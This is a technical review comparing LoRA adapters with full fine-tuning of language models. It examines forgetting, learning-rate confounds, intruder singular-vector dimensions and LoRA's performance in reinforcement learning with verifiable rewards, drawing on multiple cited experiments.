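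Models pretrained with AdamW have sparser layer inputs x than models pretrained with Muon, with more of the magnitude in a few entries. Liu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an update from the same family of optimizers as the one used in pretraining is close to the least harmful for a given amount of learning. LoRA generally can't produce such an update. It applies the optimizer to A and B separately, so the change in their product has a different form from a step on W itself.

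The proof supports this less strongly than the experiment with the two optimizers does. One of the proof's assumptions may be too strong, as they acknowledge, and "close to" allows for constant factors that could be larger than the differences they measured. The experiment is also relevant to rank. Muon's updates spread over more directions than AdamW's do, yet Muon forgot more on one pretrained model and less on the other. Forgetting seems to depend on how well an update fits the model, which the number of directions alone doesn't determine. Whether this also explains LoRA's worse trade-off is untested.

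### The same learning rate for both methods

Giving LoRA and full fine-tuning the same learning rate puts LoRA at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues did this in one of their comparisons, training three models on medical calculations at a learning rate of 0.000001. Full fine-tuning averaged 53% on the new task and LoRA averaged 18%. That rate is far too low for LoRA, so the result is weak evidence about what LoRA can learn.

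Slow learning doesn't explain why LoRA also scored lower on general abilities, at 49% against 69% for full fine-tuning. Most of that gap comes from one model, Gemma3-4B, which scored 12% after LoRA and 67% after full fine-tuning. On the two Qwen models, LoRA was only 2 to 4 points behind. It is hard to see how such a mild run could have destroyed most of Gemma's abilities, and a fault in the training or testing of that model seems at least as likely.

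Marek and colleagues also used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They continued each run until its loss on held-out mathematics began to rise, so too few training steps can't fully explain LoRA's weaker learning. We can't determine either method's frontier from a single rate, but the result does show that a method that learns less doesn't necessarily forget less.

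### Limits that no learning rate removes

A full model, like an adapter, can store only so much, and this limit causes some forgetting regardless of rank or learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, which left it little spare room. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when they penalized changes to its predictions on old text. The same model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish with almost no loss of English.

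LoRA cannot avoid this limit, because merging the adapter into the original weights leaves the adapted model's outputs unchanged and adds no weights.

When a model has room, full fine-tuning can preserve old abilities very well. Marek and colleagues had each model generate text resembling its own pretraining data, then penalized changes in its next-token predictions on that text during fine-tuning. This removed nearly all the forgetting on the mathematical text. It also worked when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In their tests on tiny models, mixing such text into the training data prevented the forgetting that high learning rates would otherwise cause. Preserving old abilities therefore requires neither a low rank nor a low learning rate.

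### What a low learning rate costs

Defenders of LoRA can reply that turning down the learning rate is not free. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, which the models could not have known before. They measured forgetting as the average change on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU:

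| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: older tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, low fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, loss-adaptive rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

At a low fixed learning rate, full fine-tuning forgot little but made only 41% of the usual improvement on Qwen and 55% on Llama. Part of this shortfall may come from too little training, since Marek and colleagues found that lower rates need proportionally more steps. But more steps take more compute, and Joshi and colleagues found that even with a third pass through the data, training at a low rate didn't match two passes at a higher one. On tasks that require a lot of new knowledge, full fine-tuning at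 a low rate may not produce the full improvement.

LoRA did better than ordinary full fine-tuning in this comparison. It learned nearly as much and forgot somewhat less. The last row of the table shows that it was possible to do much better without lowering the rank. Prashant and colleagues varied the learning rate during training, in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss. At a loss of 4 nats the rate is half what it is at 1 nat, so the model takes small steps while the new material is still surprising and larger ones later. They derived this rule from an upper limit on the forgetting at each step, whose main term is proportional to

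learning rate × √loss.

The rule keeps that product constant. Its derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, so the scores are stronger evidence for the rule than the derivation is.

This comparison probably doesn't show LoRA at its best, because Prashant and colleagues chose each baseline's checkpoint by its score on the new task. A milder LoRA run might have forgotten less while learning the new task almost as well, as a milder full fine-tuning run can. None of these comparisons combined LoRA with a loss-adaptive learning rate. Still, in the table, changing only the learning-rate schedule reduced forgetting more than switching to LoRA did.

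In the same experiments, the finding that most forgetting appears in tests where the model writes its answers held for Llama-3-8B but not for Qwen3-4B. Ordinary full fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 21.7 points on IFEval, which requires written answers, and by 3.6 points on the multiple-choice MMLU. Qwen3-4B lost 9.4 points on IFEval and 19.6 on MMLU.

### LoRA as the safer default

LoRA could also be easier to tune without causing too much forgetting, even if its best trade-off is no better than that of full fine-tuning. Most people tune for the new task and never measure forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that LoRA generally forgot less when they chose the learning rate by new-task performance alone. This supports using LoRA when forgetting won't be measured, and it is more relevant to that choice than the frontier.

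A method can work over a wider range of learning rates without offering a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers under the guidance of a copy that has seen the correct ones. Self-distillation preserved old abilities over a wider range of learning rates. But when they tuned both methods for learning and retention together, ordinary fine-tuning was about as good on two of the three tasks. LoRA might similarly have a wide range of safe learning rates but do no better than full fine-tuning when both are well tuned.

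The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA has a wide range of safe learning rates. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, LoRA kept at least 97.7% of the image model's earlier accuracy after training on pet breeds at each of four learning rates. On satellite photographs, however, LoRA's retention fell as the rate rose. The rank-7 Qwen model and the high-rate runs of Shuttleworth and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the safe range is wide.

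CLIP is also the main case in which lowering the learning rate did not remove full fine-tuning's disadvantage. But the LoRA runs adapted only two kinds of attention matrix, so the methods differed in which weights they changed as well as in rank. After training on the satellite photographs, moving a fully fine-tuned model's weights halfway back to their pretrained values raised its retention from 44% to 91%, with 94.5% accuracy on the photographs. LoRA had 86% retention and 95.2% accuracy. Halving a full-rank update therefore gave about the same balance of retention and accuracy as LoRA, as one might expect if the size of the update matters more than its rank.

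### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out what rank does by itself, researchers would need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They could start with the programming questions on a seven-billion-parameter model, where LoRA's advantage was largest. Every run would train the same matrices, with ranks from 1 to the matrices' full width.

The full-width adapter helps separate the effect of low rank from the effect of LoRA's training method. With rank 4096 on a 4096 × 4096 matrix, BA can equal any change that full fine-tuning could make, but training still adjusts two factors from LoRA's usual starting values. If a rank-16 adapter has a better frontier than a rank-4096 adapter, low rank is a plausible cause. If the two adapters perform alike and both differ from full fine-tuning, the cause is more likely the way LoRA trains a product of two matrices.

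At each rank, the researchers would try learning rates from one that barely changes the model to one at which training fails. They would save checkpoints throughout, repeat the runs, and include tests of writing code and following instructions. If low rank protects old abilities, the frontiers should get better as the rank falls. If the learning rate explains the earlier results, the frontiers should nearly coincide, and changing the learning rate should move models along a shared curve. The GPT-2 results suggest that the frontiers may instead get worse at low ranks.

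As a further check, the researchers could reduce the rank after training. They would keep only the strongest singular components of the full fine-tuning update, then scale the result to match the original score on the new task. If the truncated update forgot less, the discarded components must have caused forgetting while contributing little to learning. However, in experiments by Palit and colleagues, the strongest component of each update did most of the damage to factual recall, so a truncated update could still cause that damage.

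## Intruder dimensions in LoRA-trained weights

Shuttleworth and colleagues first reported intruder dimensions in October 2024. These are singular vectors that LoRA adds to a weight matrix, with large singular values and little similarity to the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS in 2025, they also argue that intruders cause most of the forgetting in LoRA. There is fairly good evidence, at least in language models, that LoRA produces intruders and full fine-tuning rarely does, but intruders explain less about forgetting than Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest.

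### How to find an intruder

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so only the absolute value of the similarity matters here.

Suppose a pretrained 3×3 matrix has strength 5 along the first axis, 3 along the second and 0 along the third. An update then adds strength 4 along the third axis. The singular values are now 5, 4 and 3, so the new direction ranks second. It is an intruder because its similarity to each of the two directions the pretrained matrix used is 0. If the update had only changed the first two strengths to 5.2 and 2.9, the singular vectors would have stayed the same and there would be no intruder.

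Shuttleworth and colleagues apply the same idea to each matrix in a model:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix and of the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the k singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values, usually the top 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these and every singular vector of the pretrained matrix.
4. Count a vector as an intruder if all its similarities are below a threshold ε.

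They then add up the counts over all the matrices.

In a real model, the similarities can't all be zero. A pretrained matrix typically has full rank, so it has no unused axis like the one in the example. If it is square with n rows, its n singular vectors are perpendicular and span the whole space, so the squared similarities between them and any new direction add up to 1. The largest similarity is therefore at least 1/√n, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for n = 4096. A direction reaches this minimum only if it is spread evenly over all 4096 pretrained vectors. For a random direction, the largest similarity would be about 0.06. So an intruder in a real matrix is a new mixture of many old directions.

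The number of intruder dimensions depends on the threshold ε. At ε = 0.5, each pretrained vector accounts for less than a quarter of an intruder's squared length, so an intruder must be a mix of at least five of them. The condition is much weaker at ε = 0.9, where a pretrained vector that has turned by more than about 26 degrees can count as an intruder.

The choice of k matters because lower-ranking singular vectors are easy to disturb. Many of them have nearly equal singular values, and a tiny update can mix such vectors. For example, if two vectors have singular values 3.01 and 3.00 and an update links them with strength 0.02, both turn by 38 degrees. Their similarity to the old vectors drops to 0.79, so at ε = 0.9 both would count as intruders even though the matrix has barely changed. Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined 9,840 LoRA-trained matrices in *The Intruder Threshold*. In every one,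 the gaps between the top singular values were too small for a standard theorem to limit how far even the strongest vectors could turn.

### Where intruders appear

In the RoBERTa-base models that Shuttleworth and colleagues trained, LoRA consistently produced intruders among the top 10 singular vectors at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never did at thresholds between about 0.6 and 0.9. Repeating one LoRA experiment with five random seeds barely changed the count. At rank 8, training on more data produced more intruders.

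In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256. At rank 2048, which Shuttleworth and colleagues could examine only for mathematics, it produced none, and the weights looked much like those of the fully fine-tuned model. On code, full fine-tuning also produced some intruders at high thresholds, though far fewer than LoRA. When the researchers counted intruders across the whole matrix instead of only the top 10 vectors, the two methods looked very similar on code. The researchers think this is because code is so different from the pretraining text that full fine-tuning has to change the model more.

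Other groups have also found intruders in LoRA-trained language models. *VeFA* (2025) reports them in RoBERTa-large on six language-understanding tasks. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters for several models on mathematics, using the same settings. With a threshold of 0.5, they found intruders in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8 to 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. They also found them in 45% of the adapted matrices in Mamba, which has no attention layers. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced intruders in 0.5% of the matrices in Qwen and none in Llama.

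The main exception comes from image classification. Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and several of its variants. Full fine-tuning produced some of the fewest intruders on RoBERTa-base, as expected, but some of the most on ViT-Base, an image model. The fully fine-tuned ViT-Base was also less accurate than the LoRA version on both image datasets, so its training may have been too aggressive, but the result still shows that full fine-tuning can produce intruders.

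### The effects of rank, learning rate and alpha

In the RoBERTa models, intruders became rare as the rank increased, with few or none at rank 64. This suggests that low rank causes them, but the learning rate was also 64 times higher at rank 1 than at rank 64. In a separate experiment at rank 8, Shuttleworth and colleagues varied only the learning rate. The models reached similar accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had more intruders.

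Xie and Alanwar instead found that intruders became more common as rank increased. Their standard recipe used the same learning rate at every rank and set α to twice the rank. With it, the share of Mistral matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. The decline in the RoBERTa models may therefore come largely from their lower learning rates at higher ranks. The effect may still differ at very high ranks, since the rank-2048 Llama model had no intruders and Xie and Alanwar tested no rank above 256.

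The scaling factor, α, also has a strong effect. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of twice the rank, LoRA produced intruders at every rank, including 64. Its updates also used fewer of the available directions. At rank 768, their effective rank was consistently below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was twice the rank. They take this as a reason to increase α with the rank. However, if they kept the product of α and the learning rate the same as in their main runs, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher with α at 8, and part of the apparent effect of α could come from the learning rate.

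### Why LoRA concentrates its changes

LoRA's update is a product of two matrices, and multiplying matrices can exaggerate differences between their singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1 along matching directions, BA has singular values of 9 and 1. To test whether this contributes to intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues set all of A's singular values to 1, froze A, and trained only B. This sharply reduced the number of high-ranking intruders. In ordinary LoRA training, intruders' singular values rise gradually, moving them up the ranking, while their directions keep changing.

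A high-rank adapter does not necessarily spread its changes evenly across the available directions. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained rank-896 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their measure of effective rank equals 1 when an update uses a single direction and 896 when it uses all the available directions equally. The average was 361, and adapters with higher ranks used a smaller fraction of their rank.

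Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong an update has to be in one direction to create an intruder. If the direction is random and the matrix is square, the threshold is about

θ = 1 / [(1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)],

where the σᵢ are the n pretrained singular values and z is slightly above the largest of them. Suppose the largest is 10 and all the others are 5. Each of the others contributes about 10/(100 − 25), or 0.133, so the average is about 0.133 and the threshold is about 7.5. Shuttleworth and colleagues had illustrated how intruders arise with an update stronger than the largest pretrained singular value, which would be 10 here. The formula implies that a weaker update can be enough, because the pretrained matrix already has some strength in every direction and adds to it.

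Xie and Alanwar tested the formula, which has no values fitted to the adapters, by scaling 18 trained adapters up and down. Its prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices, but using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did equally well, at 83%. The formula was more useful for telling which matrices had intruders at the adapter's normal strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. It typically overestimated the strength at which intruders appeared by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

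Xie and Alanwar attribute the near absence of intruders after full fine-tuning to its updates being spread across many directions, the equivalent of about 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest component outside the main pretrained directions reached only 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

Spreading is probably not the whole explanation, because the full fine-tuning updates also seem too small to create an intruder, however they were distributed. An update spread evenly over 385 directions has a norm about 20 times the strength of each one. If the strongest component is at 0.5% of the threshold, putting the entire Qwen update into one direction would bring it to only about 10%. This estimate could be too low if the update's strongest components lay along the main pretrained directions, which the 0.5% figure leaves out.

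### Whether intruders cause forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text. They used the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order. It was 0.971 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and 0.59 across Llama-2-7B models at different points in training. The number of intruders had no clear relationship with accuracy on the new task in either case.

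These correlations don't show that intruders cause forgetting. A higher learning rate produces more intruders, but it also tends to make the whole update larger. The RoBERTa runs in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning used high learning rates. Longer training could likewise increase both intruders and forgetting in Llama.

For stronger evidence, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders after training. In each matrix that had any, they took the highest-ranking one, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and computed

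W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, λ = 0 removes the intruder, and λ = 2 doubles the intruder's strength. In the 3×3 example, λ = 0.3 would subtract 2.8 from the intruder's strength of 4, leaving 1.2.

In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy by only 0.1%. This was the most favorable of the six Llama models at that setting. These are the relative changes for all six:

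| Training data | Rank | Accuracy on new task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics questions | 64 | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics questions | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Programming questions | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Programming questions | 64 | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Programming questions | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Forgetting fell in every model, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. A milder change (λ = 0.7) kept accuracy within 1% of its original value in five of the six models and reduced forgetting by 4 to 16% in those five. Intruder dimensions evidently cause forgetting but also contain some of what the model learned.

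As a control in RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues rescaled a pretrained singular vector ranked next to the intruder. Weakening this neighbor increased forgetting sharply and reduced accuracy more than weakening the intruder did. Weakening just any strong singular vector therefore doesn't give the same benefit. The researchers also strengthened the intruders by half, which increased forgetting considerably but left accuracy almost the same. This suggests that the intruders were already at least as strong as the new task required.

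The control does not show whether intruders are worse than the rest of the update. Weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, while weakening a pretrained vector damages the original model. Undoing part of any update should usually reduce forgetting. If the approximation of Liu and colleagues holds, it should usually reduce forgetting by a larger fraction than it reduces learning. A better control would weaken a different part of the same update by an equal amount. Palit and colleagues subtracted the strongest component of each update, and their results suggest that this component can cause most of the damage even in full fine-tuning, where intruders are rare.

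Xie and Alanwar tried to separate the effect of intruders from the effect of update size. They increased an adapter's strength only in matrices predicted to be above the intruder threshold, or only in those predicted to be below it, and kept the total norm of the change the same. On Mistral at twice the trained strength, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below it. The difference was much smaller on Qwen and Llama, where strengthening the matrices above the threshold did about 1.5 times as much damage.

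These results suggest that increasing an adapter's strength does more harm in matrices with intruders, especially in Mistral. But the two groups of matrices may differ in other ways, such as their importance to the model, and Xie and Alanwar scaled the adapters well beyond their trained strength. In another experiment on Mistral, they limited the adapter's strength in each matrix according to that matrix's threshold. This preserved old abilities about as well as reducing the strength by the same factor in every matrix. Halving the learning rate lowered the share of matrices above the threshold from 91% to 27% and reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12, with no loss on the new task. Overall update size therefore seems to explain much of the forgetting in Mistral.

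### How LoRA can have intruders and still forget less

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in the comparisons at matched accuracy. If intruders were the main reason models forget, it should have forgotten more. The rescaling experiments are consistent with this, because they compare each LoRA model only with a modified version of itself. They show that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, and removing that forgetting would widen LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning.

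In the first version of the paper by Shuttleworth and colleagues, rank-1 LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and 64 forgot less. They presented intruder dimensions as a reason low-rank LoRA does worse. In the revised experiments, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at every rank from 1 to 64, and they now use intruder dimensions to explain where LoRA's forgetting comes from.

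Even within LoRA, a large part of the forgetting remains after rescaling. Across the six Llama models and six RoBERTa models, the largest reduction in forgetting for each model ranged from 12% to 52%. The share of forgetting caused by intruders could be higher, since Shuttleworth and colleagues changed at most one intruder per matrix. It could also be lower, because weakening an intruder removes part of the update that might have caused forgetting in any case.

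Full fine-tuning can cause more forgetting without intruders because many weak changes can add up to more than one strong change. Liu and colleagues approximate forgetting as half the average squared change in a layer's output on old text. If the inputs from old text have an average squared component of 0.1 along every direction an update uses, an intruder with strength 4 causes ½ × 4² × 0.1 = 0.8 units of forgetting. A full fine-tuning update with strength 0.3 in each of 400 directions causes 400 × ½ × 0.3² × 0.1 = 1.8 units, even though none of its components is strong enough to become a leading singular vector.

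Counting intruders is a poor way to compare methods. *VeFA* finds that the number of intruders in a layer does not reliably indicate how much of the update lies in the new directions. Sawada and Goyal instead measured the share of a matrix's total strength that lies in directions with no close match among the pretrained ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this share was 96% with LoRA and 94% with full fine-tuning of the same matrices. When they added a penalty that pushed LoRA to use its available directions more evenly, the share rose to 97%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 19.6 to about 15, and the model fit the new data slightly better.

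Sawada and Goyal measured intruder dimensions more broadly than the original work did. They used a threshold of 0.9 and examined every singular vector in three matrices, so they probably counted many vectors that had only turned slightly or mixed with neighboring ones. Their results therefore do not show that strong intruders are harmless. Spreading an update more evenly should weaken its strongest directions, so the penalty may have reduced intruders as originally defined while the broader measure stayed high. They also note that their experiments do not separate the benefit of a more even update from the benefit of limiting its size.

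### Training on several tasks in a row

Intruders could matter more when a model learns a series of tasks, because each round of training can add new ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks in turn. For LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. LoRA accumulated intruders over the sequence, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the structure of the pretrained matrices. At low ranks, LoRA also lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning. At rank 1, accuracy on the first three tasks eventually fell below the original pretrained model's. Higher ranks behaved more like full fine-tuning, and forgot less than full fine-tuning on the first task.

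LoRA had a large advantage in the BERT experiment of *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning, over five runs of each. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | BERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in sequence | 6 | 4 |
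| LoRA rank | Several, from 1 upward | 8 |
| Matrices with adapters | All linear layers | Query and value matrices in attention |
| LoRA learning rate | Higher than for full fine-tuning | Same as for full fine-tuning |
| Adapter after each task | Merged, then a new one started | Not stated |
| Output layer | Retrained separately for each task before testing | Not stated |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into an answer. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained it for each task before testing, so they measured whether the rest of the model still held the information that the task needed. If the BERT study used one output layer throughout, an old task could appear forgotten just because that layer had adjusted to a newer task. Sharing would have been possible because all four tasks have two possible answers. The study lists 296,450 trainable parameters for LoRA, which is exactly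 the size of one rank-8 adapter plus one two-answer output layer. That count fits either a shared output layer or a new one for each task, and it doesn't show whether the adapter was merged.

A more serious problem is that the BERT models learned very little with LoRA. Full fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of 64.5%. Adding back the accuracy it lost on the first three tasks gives about 79%, which is roughly its average just after learning each task. The same calculation for LoRA gives 60%, compared with a final average of 59.5%. Always choosing the more common answer on these four tests would also score about 60%, so the LoRA models appear to have learned almost nothing that they could later forget. The learning rate of 0.00002, the same as for full fine-tuning, is probably far too low for LoRA.

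A longer version of the experiment suggests the same thing. After two more tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but its accuracy at recognizing paraphrases dropped by about 36 points. In that test, 68% of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would fall from 68% to 32% accuracy. LoRA's drop is about what one would expect if it had learned only a default answer, which later training reversed.

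The BERT study attributes LoRA's low forgetting to freezing most of the model, not to low rank. A further experiment compared LoRA with models in which only some layers could change. Training the last two layers caused 14.8 points of forgetting, while freezing all 12 layers and training only the small classifier on top caused 3.1. LoRA caused 2.6 in this experiment, close to the frozen model. This fits the idea that freezing protects old abilities. But without each model's accuracy, it is equally possible that the models that forgot least had learned least.

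The six-task experiment is better evidence that repeated merging can be harmful, but it doesn't establish that low rank is the reason. If the settings matched those of the main RoBERTa runs, the lowest ranks again had the highest learning rates. Fixing α at 8 also made LoRA forget much more at every rank. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) find the opposite effect of rank, with forgetting growing as the adapter's rank increases. They analyze a simplified network that learns only two tasks, the first in full and the second with LoRA, so their model can't show how damage builds up over a series of merges.

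Repeated merging seems to add intruders even when the task stays the same. Cadenhead and colleagues tested methods that train an adapter, merge it and continue with a new one on the same data. In all three comparisons, the method produced more intruders than its single-adapter counterpart. They did not measure forgetting, so it is unknown whether the extra intruders did any harm. Someone who needs to preserve earlier tasks can avoid the problem by keeping a separate adapter and output layer for each task.

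## Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a low-rank adapter falls behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. According to Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards almost never reaches that limit, and LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Later experiments mostly support this for low ranks, at least in mathematics, but high ranks were less reliable in one study. Whether the two methods forget equally is a separate question.

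### Equal rewards at rank 1

The lab used a basic policy gradient method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If 8 of 32 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 32 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Comparing answers within a group this way comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most of the studies below use.

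In the first experiments, the lab trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. It avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for full fine-tuning and for each LoRA rank. The best reward at rank 1 matched the best reward for full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. LoRA also came close to its best reward over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. As in supervised training, LoRA needed about 10 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones.

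The lab then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset, allowing answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, the reward rose almost identically for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. The models also scored similarly on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, whose problems were not used in training. Under both methods, the model began to write longer answers in which it backtracked and checked its work.

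Because the lab tuned the learning rate for each setting, neither method had an unfair advantage. However, the lab tested only models with eight billion weights, and only on mathematics. It measured reward, performance on held-out mathematics and answer length, but not forgetting, so the results don't show whether the two methods preserved the models' other abilities equally well.

### The information argument

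The lab had expected a low rank to be enough, because reinforcement learning gives a model so little information. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a policy gradient update, the reward appears only in the advantage.
2. The advantage of one answer carries about one bit of information about the reward, however long the answer is.
3. A rank-1 adapter can store more bits than all the answers in a typical run supply.
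4. Therefore, a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for reinforcement learning.

The first premise follows from the form of the update. The gradient from a single answer is

G = S × Adv,

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and Adv is the advantage, a single number. One can compute S without knowing which answers earn a reward, so S reveals nothing about the reward function R. For the second premise, the lab uses a standard result from information theory. Given the training so far,

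I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv).

Here I(G; R) is the number of bits of information the gradient contains about the reward function, and H(Adv) is the average number of bits needed to record the advantage. For a reward of 0 or 1, H(Adv) is about one bit per answer. Supervised training provides roughly one bit per token, so for answers thousands of tokens long, it provides about a thousand times more information per token than reinforcement learning.

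On MATH, the lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, one per answer. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 6 million bits, nearly 19 times that amount. The lab makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the full run produced 5.3 million answers, or 5.3 million bits. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's result.

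The figure of 320,000 bits is probably much too high. The reward for an answer provides a full bit only if the model is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the model is right 99% of the time, the reward provides 0.08 bits. Rewards for different answers to the same problem also provide overlapping information. Suppose a problem has a single correct result and all 32 attempts give different results. The rewards can show only which of the 32 is correct, or that none is. Those 33 possibilities amount to at most about 5 bits for the whole group, instead of 32. For 10,000 such problems, the limit would be about 50,000 bits.

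The inference is weaker than the premises. The bound limits how much information an update can carry about the reward function, but not how complicated the update has to be. Suppose the rewards show which of two full-rank changes to a weight matrix improves the model. One bit is enough to choose between them, but a rank-1 adapter can't make either change. The gradient S covers every weight and depends on everything the model has already learned, so a few bits could in principle select a high-rank change.

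We therefore need experiments to tell whether the useful changes fit into a low rank, and the results so far are encouraging. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, which can hold at most 416 bits at 32 bits each, and still got a large gain on GSM8K.

Even when an adapter can represent a good solution, training may not find it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used adapters small enough to prove guarantees about performance on new problems. They first trained a model with ordinary LoRA and reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny adapter to imitate it, with the first model scoring every token that the second one wrote. In mathematics, the tiny adapter earned about 10% more reward this way than when it was trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number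 of steps.

The tiny adapter could evidently represent a better solution than reinforcement learning had found by then, although more training steps might have closed the gap. After imitation and further compression, the tiny adapters kept 84 to 97% of the ordinary LoRA models' performance across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

Thinking Machines Lab adds that the estimate of one bit per answer may apply only to policy gradient methods, since an algorithm that also learns to predict its environment could extract more information from each answer.

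### A replication and a collapse

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 experiment in the guide to TRL, its library for training models. It trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The average training reward followed the same curve for both methods. The experiment is a useful check with a different model and different software, but Hugging Face lists only one learning rate for each method and shows no results on held-out problems.

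A more detailed study both supports the claim about low ranks and raises a new problem. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. They made one pass through the problems, with eight answers to each and 64 answers per batch. The table also gives the effective rank of the updates, averaged over the adapted matrices:

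| LoRA rank | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.29% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.29% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% in the matching run and between 64% and 78% over three runs with different random seeds, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning at ranks 1 to 32, but its accuracy collapsed between ranks 64 and 128.

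A lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. The run used about 43,000 answers, which supply at most 43,000 bits of information, and the rank-128 adapter has 348 million parameters. The number of directions the update uses doesn't explain it either, since the failed rank-256 update had a higher effective rank than the successful rank-64 one.

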